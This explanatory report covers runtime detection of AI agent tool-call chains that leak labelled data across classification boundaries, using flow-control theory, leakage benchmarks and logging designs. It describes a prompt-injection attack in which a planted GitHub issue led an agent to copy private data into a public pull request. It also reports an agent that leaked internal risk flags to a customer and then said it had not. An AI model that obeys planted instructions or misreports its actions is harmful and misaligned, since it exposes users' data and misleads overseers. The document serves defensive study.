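# Runtime detection of AI agent tool-call chains that move data across classification boundaries

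## What it means for a chain of tool calls to cross a classification boundary

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with other software, such as searching files, querying databases or sending messages. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model then produces either another call or a final answer.

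An agent with access to company files can read a document that few people may see and, in a later call, put its contents where many people can read them, even if it has permission for every call. Computer scientists developed most of the theory for this in the 1970s for military computers, and much of it applies to agents. But a language model seldom copies a file whole. It summarises, rewords and mixes what it has read, so the result may look nothing like the original. Runtime detection is the attempt to recognise such a series of calls, either while the agent works or from the record afterwards.

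### Tool calls and traces

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests and results. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Anthropic reports that developers now download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month (*Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). The AI application, which the MCP documentation calls the host, connects to one or more servers. Each server offers tools, such as one that searches a file store or one that posts to a chat system.

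The Model Context Protocol specification page *Tools* (2026) gives an example of a tool call. The request contains the tool name "get_weather" and the argument "New York", and the result is a line of text with the temperature and conditions. Neither message includes a label showing who may see the data.

An agent's trace is the ordered record of its tool calls, with their arguments and results. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for everything an agent run produces or consumes, including memory operations and messages between agents. The paper studies traces because a final answer, even a correct one, does not show which steps led to it. That applies to boundary crossings too. An assistant's last message may be "Done, I've posted the update", but only the trace contains both the file it read and the text it posted.

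MCP does not give servers this record. The protocol has no session of its own, so a server cannot rely on the connection to link one call to the next. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 revision removed the session identifier. The same revision documents a convention for attaching trace identifiers from OpenTelemetry, a standard for following a request through several pieces of software. A company can use these identifiers to link the calls. Without them, the chat server receives a post but no indication of the file read that preceded it. The host handles both calls, so it is the natural place for a monitor.

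### Labels and the flow rule

A classification label determines who may see a piece of data. Suppose a company uses three labels, from lowest to highest: Public, Internal and Restricted. Each destination for data has a clearance, which is the highest label that everyone with access to it is allowed to see. If a chat channel includes one outside contractor who may see only Public data, the channel has Public clearance, even if everyone else in it is an employee. Data may flow to a destination only if the destination's clearance is at least as high as the data's label.

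A chain of tool calls crosses a classification boundary when it leaves data somewhere the data's label does not allow. The chain starts at a source, a call that brings in labelled data, and ends at a sink, a call that can send data out or store it elsewhere. The sink can be inside the company. For example, an agent that copies a Restricted figure into an Internal note has crossed a boundary, even if nobody opens the note.

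The rule goes back to Bell and LaPadula (1973), *Secure Computer Systems*, a MITRE Corporation technical report that precisely defined "security" and "compromise" for a computer system. The next volume added a restriction on writing, known as the star-property. Bell (1974), in a later volume, explained the reasoning. A program that can read a higher file and write to a lower one might copy the higher file's contents into the lower one. The lower file's recorded level would then no longer match its contents, and the system would be enforcing its rules on a false record. So the system has to refuse that combination of read and write access in advance, whether or not the program would misuse it. Bell allowed one exemption, for programs that someone has shown will never mix levels in this way, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that for a language model today.

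*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) states the two requirements in the form that textbooks still use. A program may read only data at or below its own level, and it may write only to places at or above it. The second rule applies to programs but not to people. A person with a Secret clearance may write an Unclassified memo because people are trusted to leave the secrets out. Software is not trusted to do so because it may contain hidden instructions from someone else. On this account, an agent counts as software even though it writes memos like a person.

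Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, turned the rule into algebra. She wrote A → B when information of class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B, the join, for the class of anything that combines the two. Under a few mild assumptions the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class above both. With labels in a single line the algebra is very simple. Number Public 1, Internal 2 and Restricted 3. Then

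- class i may flow to class j exactly when i ≤ j;
- the join of classes i and j is class max(i, j).

A message that draws on an Internal file (level 2) and a Restricted file (level 3) is Restricted, because it takes the higher level. It may not go to a Public channel (level 1), because data may not move to a lower level.

Under her definition, information flows from one object to another whenever the first affects the value of the second, so paraphrasing data counts as a flow, just as copying it does. She left out covert channels, where a program signals through effects such as the load it puts on the machine.

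### Why permission on each call is not enough

For example, someone in the personnel department asks a company's AI assistant to prepare a project update, and the assistant makes four tool calls.

| Call | Data or destination | Level | Permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search files | Project documents | Internal | Passes: the user may search them |
| 2. Read a file | Salary file | Restricted | Passes: the user works with salaries |
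| 3. Read a calendar | Team calendar | Internal | Passes: the user is on the team |
| 4. Post a message | Channel that contractors also read | Public clearance | Passes: the user is a member |

Each check here works correctly. The file store checks whether this user may read the salary file, and the chat system checks whether this user may post in the channel, but nothing checks whether data from the file may go into the channel. Denning made this complaint about the systems of her day: their controls governed "immediate access" to objects and ignored the paths that a set of access rights opens up between them.

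In Sandhu's illustration, Tom lets Dick read a confidential file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick copies the contents into a new file, and because he owns the copy, he can let Harry read it. Even if Dick is loyal, a text editor that Harry wrote can make the copy without Dick's knowledge when Dick uses it.

Denning also proved that if each operation in a sequence is secure, the whole sequence is secure. This is consistent with the point above because her checks are on flows. Her check on the fourth call would compare the channel's clearance with the joined label of everything that had influenced the message, whereas an ordinary permission check compares the channel's member list with the user's name. Checking calls one at a time is therefore fine in principle, provided each call arrives with the label of its history, but MCP calls ordinarily arrive without it.

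Fixing the assistant's level at the start of each session, as several systems of the 1970s did with their programs, avoids the problem without a detector. An assistant set to Restricted may read salaries but not post to contractors, and one set to Public may do the reverse. This is safe and probably the right choice for many tasks, but it rules out sessions that need to do both, some of which are legitimate.

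### Three endings to the same session

The fourth call can go several ways, and a detector ought to treat them differently.

In variant A, the salary file lists a new analyst at $84,000, and the assistant posts that she "comes in at a little over eighty thousand". The post doesn't repeat the file's exact figure, but it is still a crossing because it puts Restricted data in a channel with Public clearance. A detector should stop the post, or raise an alarm if it has already gone out.

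Variant B has the same four calls in the same order, with the same files and channel, but the post contains only a meeting time, Thursday at ten. The calendar is Internal, so sharing even the time with contractors needs approval, which an authorised manager has given. An authorised decision to lower a label or permit a particular transfer is called a declassification. The detector should let this post through. Variant B is a hard negative, a harmless case that closely resembles a real violation.

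A and B differ in whether the salary affected the words of the post. If the file had listed a different figure, only the post in A would have changed. But a monitor normally observes one run, so it cannot check what would have happened in another. It can estimate from the text whether the salary affected the post, with some risk of error, or it can assume that it did. For programs whose workings nobody has inspected, Sandhu recommends treating every possible flow from something read to something written as if it had occurred. A monitor that follows this rule would stop both posts.

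In variant C, the assistant sends the salary to an outside payroll firm instead of posting to the channel. The firm's contract with the company entitles it to receive salaries. Judged by labels alone, this is a clearer crossing than A because the exact figure leaves the company, but payroll can't be run without the transfer. The contract in effect declassifies one kind of data for one recipient. If both match, the detector should allow the transfer and record it. It should raise an alarm if the assistant also attaches medical records or picks a different firm with a similar name. The detector can make these distinctions only if someone has entered the contract in a form it can consult. Otherwise, it has little basis for distinguishing C from theft.

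### Crossings and hijacked agents

None of the three variants involves an attacker. Much of the published work on agent security instead concerns prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read and the model follows them. Prompt injection can cause data to cross a classification boundary, but it doesn't always, since a hijacked agent might delete files without moving any data. An agent can also leak a salary by mistake when no injection has occurred.

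Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes one scenario of each kind. In the first, a stranger opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for material from a private one. An agent with access to both then posts the private material as a public comment. In the second, which involves no stranger, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has sent him a question. Microsoft uses lists of permitted readers as labels, so the join of two labels is the overlap of their lists. The overlap of {Alex, Priya} and {Alex, Marco} is {Alex}, so the agent may not send Marco the reply without Alex's approval. The overlap is the same whether or not the reply mentions sales, so even a reply about lunch would need his approval, which is another case of variant B.

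Microsoft's sample rule for posting to a Teams channel can protect against hijacking without protecting a classification boundary. The rule first tests whether the agent's context is trusted, meaning that it contains nothing an outsider could have written. If so, the rule allows the post without comparing the channel's members with the permitted readers. This makes sense as a defence against prompt injection, but it would let variant A through if the company treats its own files as trusted. Microsoft gives no detection rates for either scenario.

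### During the run or afterwards

A runtime monitor acts after the model chooses a call and before the call is sent. At the fourth call, it has the results of the first three and the proposed text of the post, and it can still prevent the crossing. Microsoft's design can allow the call, block it, or ask a person. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that the application show the user a call's inputs before sending them, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. Microsoft objects that routine human approval scales poorly and wears down people's attention.

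A check run after a session ends cannot prevent a leak. By then contractors may have read the post, and deleting it will not undo that. The company can still find out who saw it, remove the copy and fix whatever let it through. A later check also has advantages in detection. It can use the whole trace, including calls made after the suspicious one, and can spend minutes on a case where a live monitor has perhaps a second. It can also compare several sessions, which matters if one session saves a salary in a note and another posts the note a week later. False alarms do less harm too, since they take up a reviewer's time but do not interrupt anyone's work.

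### Measures of a detector

Recall is the share of real crossings that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real crossings. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are real crossings. When prevalence is low, precision can be poor even with a small false-positive rate. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random real crossing above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

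All of these depend on what the evaluator counts as a case, which may be a single call or a whole session, and on what counts as a real crossing. Variant C is awkward to score because stopping the payroll transfer improves a detector's recall if the evaluator treats every flow that breaks the label order as a real crossing, but is a false alarm if the evaluator honours the contract.

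## How often agents carry restricted data across a boundary

Restricted data can reach the wrong readers through prompt injection, but it can also get there with no outsider involved. Sometimes the agent includes sensitive data that nobody asked for, like the salary in variant A. Sometimes the crossing is a required transfer, meaning the user's task can't succeed without it, as with the payroll run in variant C.

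All of these cases can produce much the same trace, with a read from a restricted source followed by a write somewhere else. But a monitor should block a transfer that an outsider set up. If the agent only added salaries to a message that didn't need them, the monitor could remove the salaries and let the rest through.

### A planted instruction

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack that plants instructions on GitHub, where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, and the company's researchers opened one that contained instructions for an agent. The repository's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue and copied material from the owner's private repositories, including the owner's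 salary, into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository.

Every tool in the chain worked as intended. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also notes that the attack exploits no bug in the GitHub server. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but according to Invariant Labs, many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant Labs sells protection against such attacks and built the repositories for the demonstration. The exploit therefore shows that this kind of crossing can happen, but not how often it does.

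### The same crossings without an attacker

*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 147 office and programming tasks with no attacker. Eight MCP servers gave the agents access to files, a code repository, a database, a browser, web requests, a store of notes, the time, and shell commands. The researchers planted fake credentials, such as passwords and API keys, in the workspace. Software then checked whether the same strings appeared in later tool calls that wrote or sent data.

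Of the 147 tasks, 108 gave the agent a chance to spread a credential, with 12 tasks for each of nine paths from source to sink. Another 27 were hard negatives, such as reporting how many tables a database has, and 12 were controls, such as checking the time in several time zones. Five models ran the tasks in several versions of the workspace, which produced 723 traces per model and 3,615 in all. The main rates come from the three versions that contained the primary sets of fake credentials, which account for 387 traces per model.

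GPT-5.4 copied at least one credential in 23.3% of its 387 traces. Some of those copies were what the user had asked for, so Li and colleagues sorted the tasks before running any of them. They classed a transfer as required if the prompt asked for the data unchanged, the credentials were inseparable from that data, and replacing them with placeholders would have disobeyed the instruction. Copying a whole project to a new folder is therefore a required transfer. Copying a password into a handoff document for a successor is avoidable, because the agent can describe the systems without it.

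The table gives the number of traces in which GPT-5.4 copied a credential. It omits the 12 control tasks, which belong to no path.

| Path | Required | Avoidable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page to local file, notes or database | 15 of 18 | 14 of 21 | 74.4% |
| Chain through several systems | 15 of 15 | 3 of 24 | 46.2% |
| File to file | 12 of 21 | 0 of 18 | 30.8% |
| Database to exported file or notes | 6 of 6 | 5 of 33 | 28.2% |
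| Configuration file to script | none | 8 of 39 | 20.5% |
| Old versions of code to review | 3 of 3 | 3 of 36 | 15.4% |
| Sensitive file to shell command | none | 5 of 39 | 12.8% |
| File to documentation | none | 1 of 39 | 2.6% |
| Secrets met by chance during other work | none | 0 of 39 | 0.0% |
| All paths | 51 of 63 (81.0%) | 39 of 288 (13.5%) | 25.6% |

A detector that flagged every copied credential would have raised 90 alarms on these traces, 51 of them for transfers that the user's instruction required. The proportion depends on the model. MiniMax-M2.7 made many more avoidable copies, so required transfers were only about a third of its total.

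A transfer that a task requires may still be unauthorised. For example, a user can tell an agent to copy a project into a folder that contractors read, even if the user has no right to share it with them. The benchmark can't identify such cases because its labels depend on the wording of the prompt and not on who is allowed to read the destination. For the same reason, some of the copies may not cross a classification boundary. In one task, the agent took API keys from an internal web page and wrote them into a local database, which is harmless if everyone who can read the database is allowed to see the keys. The benchmark therefore measures credentials moving between tools without an attack, which only approximates boundary crossing.

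### Why the path matters

The 74.4% figure for web pages includes both required and avoidable transfers, but the avoidable rate on that path alone was still 66.7%. Excluding that path lowers GPT-5.4's avoidable rate from 13.5% to about 9%.

Li and colleagues suggest that web pages are harder for an agent because they mix credentials with the information it needs. A database query can leave out the password column, but a web page arrives as one block of text that the agent has to filter itself. This is a hypothesis, though one of their cases fits it well. GPT-5.4 copied a database password and a service key in all three runs when asked for a monitoring report based on an administrator's page. When given an explicit rule to redact such values, it finished the report three times without copying either.

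Some of the copies were less serious. In a task to write a project status report, GPT-5.4 copied the administrator's email address in all three runs. Many companies wouldn't mind that, so 66.7% probably overstates the rate of damaging leaks. The rates for single paths are also rough, since each is based on 39 traces. The 95% confidence interval for the 74.4% rate is 58.9% to 85.4%.

The avoidable rate also varied by model, at 11.5% for GPT-5.2, 13.5% for GPT-5.4, 27.1% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 36.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 41.3% for MiniMax-M2.7. MiniMax-M2.7 completed the most tasks (92.2%) but also leaked the most. In a regression on the avoidable cases, however, the path predicted copying about twice as well as the model did. All five models copied credentials from web pages in at least two thirds of traces, and none copied secrets in more than about 5% of the traces where it came across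 them by chance. The model made a large difference on some other paths, such as reviews of old code versions, where GPT-5.4 leaked data in 15.4% of traces and MiniMax-M2.7 in 74.4%.

This is useful to anyone who can inspect only some sessions closely, because a monitor can identify the path before it can detect whether anything has leaked. Sessions in which the agent has read internal web pages seem a sensible place to start.

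### Telling the agent not to

Li and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the prompt. The mildest was a general reminder about privacy. A stricter version named the kinds of values to redact, and the most detailed explained the risk of moving data from source to sink and gave examples of safe output. The rates below cover about 108 tasks per model and count both required and avoidable transfers.

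| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 47.2% | 50.9% |
| General reminder | 19.6% | 47.2% | 48.1% |
| Redaction rules | 4.7% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Detailed explanation | 1.9% | 12.0% | 26.9% |

The general reminder had little effect on GPT-5.4 and almost none on the other two models. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 in all three versions of the workspace, and the detailed instruction cut avoidable copies from 13.9% of traces to 0.3%. The share of tasks completed stayed at around 80%.

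That result looks almost too good. By subtraction, the published counts imply that the same instruction also cut GPT-5.4's required transfers from about 48 of 60 traces to about 8. A task with a required transfer is supposed to fail if the agent redacts the data, so the completion rate should have dropped by up to ten percentage points, but it rose by one. Either many of those transfers weren't required, or the completion test doesn't check whether the values arrived. A company that copied the instruction might stop its leaks but end up with backups that contain placeholders instead of passwords.

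MiniMax-M2.7, which follows instructions less reliably, kept copying credentials in more than a quarter of traces. Blocking the writes doesn't depend on the model following instructions, and in a small pilot on DeepSeek-V4-Flash it reduced the rate of copying but didn't eliminate it.

### How far to trust the rates

All 147 tasks are synthetic, and the researchers always put credentials within the agent's reach. Many sessions in a company would never touch a secret, so 13.5% is not an estimate of prevalence there. The eight servers also exclude email and cloud storage, two obvious ways for data to leave.

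The counting has errors in both directions. It matches exact strings, so it would miss variant A's "a little over eighty thousand". The researchers also treated a transfer as avoidable by default whenever the prompt contained no verb such as "copy" or "export", so they describe the avoidable rate as an upper bound.

They also assigned the required and avoidable labels themselves. Two people outside the team later labelled all the tasks independently and agreed on 138 of 147. High agreement was easy to reach because most tasks clearly belong to one category. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.87). People with a written rubric and plenty of time still disagree about which transfers a task needs, so a live detector will presumably get some of those wrong too.

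### Other evaluations

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, with 12 tasks, three unnamed models and no attacker. Each institute ran every task ten times per model. One task was to move build settings from a private repository to a public template. The settings contained deployment tokens and server keys, so copying them in full would move data from Restricted to Public. Two models met every criterion for doing the task correctly, but no model met all the safety criteria in more than 10% of runs.

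Over whole task sets, 36.5% to 100% of runs met every safety criterion, depending on the model, the tasks and the institute. The failures weren't all boundary crossings, since the criteria also covered mistakes such as inviting the wrong person to a meeting. Another language model scored the runs, and people checked a tenth of the traces.

In one trace from this exercise, an agent handling a refund noted in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags. It then told the customer about them, and afterwards reported that it hadn't. A monitor should therefore judge by what the agent sent. A reply that contains no restricted data doesn't rule out a leak, because data can also escape through less obvious sinks. Those listed in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) include the agent's memory and the log where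 the surrounding software stores the arguments of every call unredacted.

In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) simulated 125 company workflows, each with four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the recipient shouldn't get. Nine models disclosed at least one of the sensitive pieces in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but this was partly because it failed to do the task, delivering only 53% of what the recipients needed.

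Agents generally disclosed sensitive material less often to outsiders than to colleagues. GPT-5 did so in 16.7% of cases with an external recipient and 41.7% of cases between peers in the same company. If real agents behave this way, a monitor that checks only messages leaving the company will miss the more common kind of crossing. The data were synthetic here too, and "sensitive" meant inappropriate for that recipient and did not depend on a classification label. A language model again scored the results and agreed with human judgements 83% to 91% of the time.

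Some published rates are much higher because they cover more than boundary crossings. In *ToolMinimize* (2026), 81% to 88% of tool calls on 20 tasks carried at least one sensitive item that the task didn't need. GPT-4o's rate was still 36% with a privacy instruction. An unneeded item crosses no boundary if everyone with access to the tool's data is allowed to see it.

### Evidence from real work

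Newer models have replaced the ones in these evaluations, so the rates may have changed. Data from real use are even scarcer. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* found secrets in 3.2% of public commits (saved changes to code) that programmers made with the coding agent Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian notes that people still decide what to accept and publish. Programmers who use Claude Code may also work on different kinds of projects, perhaps ones that need more API keys, so the gap can't be attributed to the agent alone.

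The *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) contains real agent sessions. In 0.76% of them, the prompt included identifiers from live systems, such as internal hostnames. Users had pasted these in themselves, so the figure measures what goes into an agent, not where the agent sends it. No public study seems to have counted crossings in the traces of a company's own agents, which Li and colleagues call a natural next step, so the prevalence of crossings in ordinary use is unknown.

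## Recording the calls and labelling the data

To count or stop boundary crossings by its own agents, a company needs a complete record of the agents' tool calls and labels on the data those calls handle. Both are hard to get because agents do some things outside the software that keeps the log, and they read many files that nobody has labelled.

### Where to record the calls

A company can record calls in the agent framework (the program that runs the model and sends its tool calls), in a gateway that passes messages between the framework and the MCP servers, in the tools themselves, or in the operating system.

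| Recording point | What it records | What it misses | Can it stop a call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Prompts, model output, and the arguments and results of calls | What a tool does once it has started, such as launching other programs | Yes |
| Gateway | Arguments and results of MCP calls that pass through it | Built-in tools, and servers that the framework contacts directly | Yes |
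| Tool | Its own requests, and the file or channel they concern | Calls to other tools | Only calls to itself |
| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections on one machine | The reason for an action, and anything on a remote server | Yes, with suitable software |

The framework has both the model's input and its output, so it is the most useful place to check whether a salary has reached a message. However, it can miss what happens inside a shell command. If an agent runs a script that reads the salary file and uploads it, the framework may log a single call, "run script", with no separate source or sink.

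Framework logs don't always include the text either. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which still has "Development" status, defines standard fields for the agent, the conversation and the data source, but makes recording the messages optional. A monitor with only the basic fields could detect that the assistant read the salary file and then posted to contractors, but not whether the post included the salary (variant A) or only a meeting time (variant B).

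A gateway works with any framework, but only if someone lists it in the framework's settings in place of the real servers. If a user later adds a server directly, the gateway has no record of calls to that server.

Recording in the operating system closes the gap that shell commands leave. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. It reads the agent's traffic with the model before encryption and after decryption. It also records the programs the agent starts, the files they open and the connections they make. It links an action to a model response if the agent started the program directly or through another program, if the action follows within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if a file name or command from the response appears in the action.

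In one test, hidden instructions on a web page made a coding agent send a system file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole chain, and a second language model recognised the attack from the record. This was a single case, and AgentSight only observes attacks and does not block them. AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average.

AgentSight loses the connection between an agent and its actions when they happen much later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent that writes a script which the operating system runs an hour later. The script's process doesn't descend from the agent, and it starts long after the time window has closed. AgentLoupe therefore attaches an identifier to the file itself, and any program that later opens the file inherits the identifier. The identifier records which exchange with the model the file came from.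 It isn't a classification label, because it doesn't record who may see the file.

In another test, AgentLoupe linked two separate sessions through a file that the first wrote and the second read. A salary saved in a note and posted a week later would follow the same pattern, as long as the note is a file on that machine. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often AgentLoupe's identifiers spread too far or get lost.

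Matching a tool call to a program can also go wrong. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) links the two only if exactly one recorded program fits, and otherwise leaves the match blank. The link is still false if the recorder missed the real program and an unrelated one fits. The portable recorder takes snapshots at intervals, so it can miss short-lived programs. The recorder increased median running times by 62% to 409%, but these figures aren't comparable with AgentSight's because the workloads were file operations with no waiting for a model.

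Commercial vendors also claim their products can block actions at this level. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, Sysdig says that it counts about seven operating-system processes for each action in an agent's log, and that its product can hold or block an action before it completes. Most of the seven processes are presumably routine.

If agents work only with documents and chat through MCP, recording in the framework or a gateway is probably enough. Recording in the operating system becomes important when they can run commands.

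### Joining the records

Suppose the assistant from the personnel example hands the salary file to a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of a job and returns its answer. The read of the Restricted file appears only in the sub-agent's record, and the post appears only in the main assistant's record, which has a few sentences from the sub-agent in place of the file. A monitor has to join the two records to find the crossing.

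The simplest way to link the calls in a job is to give them a shared identifier. The Model Context Protocol's convention puts trace identifiers in `_meta`, a field for extra information in each message. These identifiers group calls that triggered one another, but a single job can include calls with no such connection, for example when an agent searches several systems in parallel.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) gives three reasons why session identifiers don't solve this: sub-agents often run in other software with their own sessions, a retry can open a new session for the same job, and a plain identifier doesn't record who handed work to whom.

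They also prove that the assignment of calls to jobs can't in general be recovered from a log that never recorded it. Suppose an agent reads the salary file for one job and posts to contractors for another, in two separate contexts. The log could look exactly like that of one job that did both. A monitor that wrongly merges the jobs raises a false alarm, and one that wrongly splits a single job misses a crossing. (The two assignments in Mishra and Sharad's own six-call example turn out to be identical, but the proof doesn't depend on the example.)

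Their solution is a gateway that marks each call, as it happens, with its delegation, meaning the authority a user gives an agent for a job. When the agent passes work to a sub-agent, the record links the new delegation to the old one, so an investigator can list everything that followed from the original request. An entry can include a sensitivity label but doesn't have to include the text. Like basic framework logs, these entries would show that the assistant read a Restricted file and posted to contractors, but not what it posted.

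A similar approach worked at a financial institution that used an agent to check customers' identities. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that the institution's logs of MCP calls didn't include the case number, so auditors couldn't trace a decision to the documents behind it. Once every tool had to accept the case number and pass it on, auditors could reconstruct the chain for any case. The drawback was that developers had to change the existing tools.

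The record should also identify the person behind the agent, since permissions and approvals belong to people. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity in the company directory, but that identifies only the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments. The paper infers that accountability is missing in about three quarters of deployments. That seems too strong, because an organisation that can trace actions in most of its systems would still have answered no.

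Wong and Chen warn that when identifiers are missing and sub-agents overlap, matching records by time can attribute one agent's actions to another. They consider this potentially worse than marking the agent as "unknown".

### Where labels come from

The best labels often come from existing access controls. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the results of GitHub's MCP server. The labels mark each file as private or public according to its repository's settings. An email's recipient list can serve as its label. Such labels need no guesswork, but they can be coarse, since a lunch menu in a private repository gets the same label as a salary list.

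For everything else, a company can use an automatic classifier. The simplest classifiers look for patterns, such as the format of a card number. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) uses 1,000 documents to compare 48 such patterns with a language model trained for the task. The table shows the share of each document type that each method classified correctly.

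| Type of document | Patterns | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 87.2% | 98.0% |
| Credentials | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| Financial | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| Confidential | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Medical | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| All types, including two not listed | 52.7% | 95.0% |

Patterns find passwords fairly well because passwords and keys have a recognisable form. They found no confidential documents, since nothing in the format of a military order marks it as secret. The model's perfect scores may not carry over to a real company, whose documents are likely to be less clear-cut.

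Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't determine who may see a document. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) measured content type and access separately. It compared the researchers' own labels for 105 synthetic clinic documents with labels from six models, one of them tested in two settings. The models chose the right type of content, such as clinical or financial, for 78% to 86% of documents, but reproduced the list of roles allowed to read a document for only 23% to 80%. GPT-5.4 had the highest score for content type but the lowest for role lists.

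The models were worse at identifying who may read a record than what type of content it holds, because a medical record's contents show that it is a medical record, but not whether this clinic lets its nurses read it. A classification label in this report is closer to the list of readers than to the type of content, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. However, one annotator wrote the reference labels, and some of the models' answers may have been reasonable alternatives.

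The models' labels also varied between attempts. Thornton and colleagues had each model label the documents five times with identical instructions. Depending on the model, between 13 and 124 of 2,520 decisions about whether a given person could have a given document changed across the attempts. A majority vote over the five attempts didn't reliably help. With Sonnet 5, the vote wrongly released documents in 66 cases, more than any single attempt.

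People make labelling mistakes too. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) found that a person and a model agreed on the sensitivity level of only 36 of 60 records. On review, the person was right in 17 of the 24 disagreements and the model in 6, with one left undecided. The middle level caused particular trouble, and the study dropped sensitivity from its measurements. A company that asks staff to choose between Public, Internal and Restricted can expect similar disagreements about Internal.

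Data-loss-prevention software instead checks the outgoing text itself. Microsoft's Purview inspects the arguments of a tool call and can block sensitive data in them. It could help stop an attack Microsoft describes, in which someone alters the description of an invoice-checking tool so that a finance agent attaches a summary of thirty unpaid invoices to its request. This check needs no trace, because the sensitive data is in the call. But to stop variant A, it would have to recognise "a little over eighty thousand" as a salary, and it would block the payroll transfer in variant C unless someone had entered an exception. Microsoft gives no detection rates for it.

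### Labels on data and labels on tools

Labelling every document is a lot of work, and a company has far fewer tools than documents. Ntousakis (2026) therefore labels tools instead in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University. In his system, SAMOS, each tool has one label for the data it reads and one for the places it writes to. The tool's developer or an administrator sets each label to high or low. A gateway keeps a level for the session and checks every call against it.

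Ntousakis tried SAMOS on the GitHub attack from the previous section. When the agent reads the planted issue in the public repository, the gateway sets the session to low. The gateway then refuses to let the agent open a private repository. This stops the attack but is stricter than the flow rule, which lets a program read public data and then private data as long as it writes nothing to a public place afterwards. Under the gateway's policy, an assistant that looked something up on a public website could not open an internal file in the same session. The thesis reports no error rates and no other cases.

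The GitHub case also shows the main problem with tool labels. The same tool reads files from public and private repositories, so neither a high nor a low label is right for it. Ntousakis suggests that developers either split the tool into one for public files and one for private files, or change it to return a label with each result, which amounts to labelling the data.

Company file stores have the same problem. Suppose a tool can open 1,000 files, of which 10 are Restricted and the rest Internal. If an administrator labels the tool high, the monitor treats 990 Internal files as Restricted, and if the label is low, it misses the 10 Restricted files. Two levels also can't represent the three classes Public, Internal and Restricted, a limitation Ntousakis acknowledges. Tool labels make sense for a tool that does one thing, such as a payroll database or a public weather service, but I would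 not rely on them for a general file reader.

In Microsoft's design, servers that can supply labels add one to the `_meta` field of each result. The framework combines this label with those of the data the agent has already read, and attaches the combined label to the next call. A label can cover a whole message or one part of it, so the text of a chat post can have a different label from the channel's name. A part without its own label inherits the label of the part that contains it.

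The rules, by contrast, belong to the tools. A server can include a policy with each tool it lists, and the framework evaluates that policy before sending a call. This division makes sense because the file store has information about the file and the chat system has information about the channel. Frameworks that don't support the scheme can still use the servers, but without its protection.

Most servers don't supply labels, so Microsoft also published a gateway that adds them. For each tool, someone has to describe the structure of its results, write a short function that determines each result's label, and choose or write a policy. If no one does this, the gateway can use general descriptions that MCP tools may already have. For example, it can treat all results from a tool that requires a login as private. This is a tool-level label, with the same weakness as in SAMOS. Support in GitHub's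 Copilot command-line agent is experimental and doesn't yet cover all tools.

Labelling parts of a result helps only while the parts stay separate, and the model can mix them once they are in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists choosing which parts to track separately as a remaining challenge.

### The clearance of a destination

If a channel has even one contractor in it, its clearance drops to Public. A single label on the posting tool can't represent each channel's clearance, because the same tool posts to every channel.

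Microsoft's sample policy for Teams looks up the channel's members at the time of the call. It removes everyone who is allowed to read the message. If nobody is left, the post may go ahead, and otherwise the user gets a question that identifies the people who would newly see the content. (As described earlier, the policy skips this comparison when it trusts the agent's context.)

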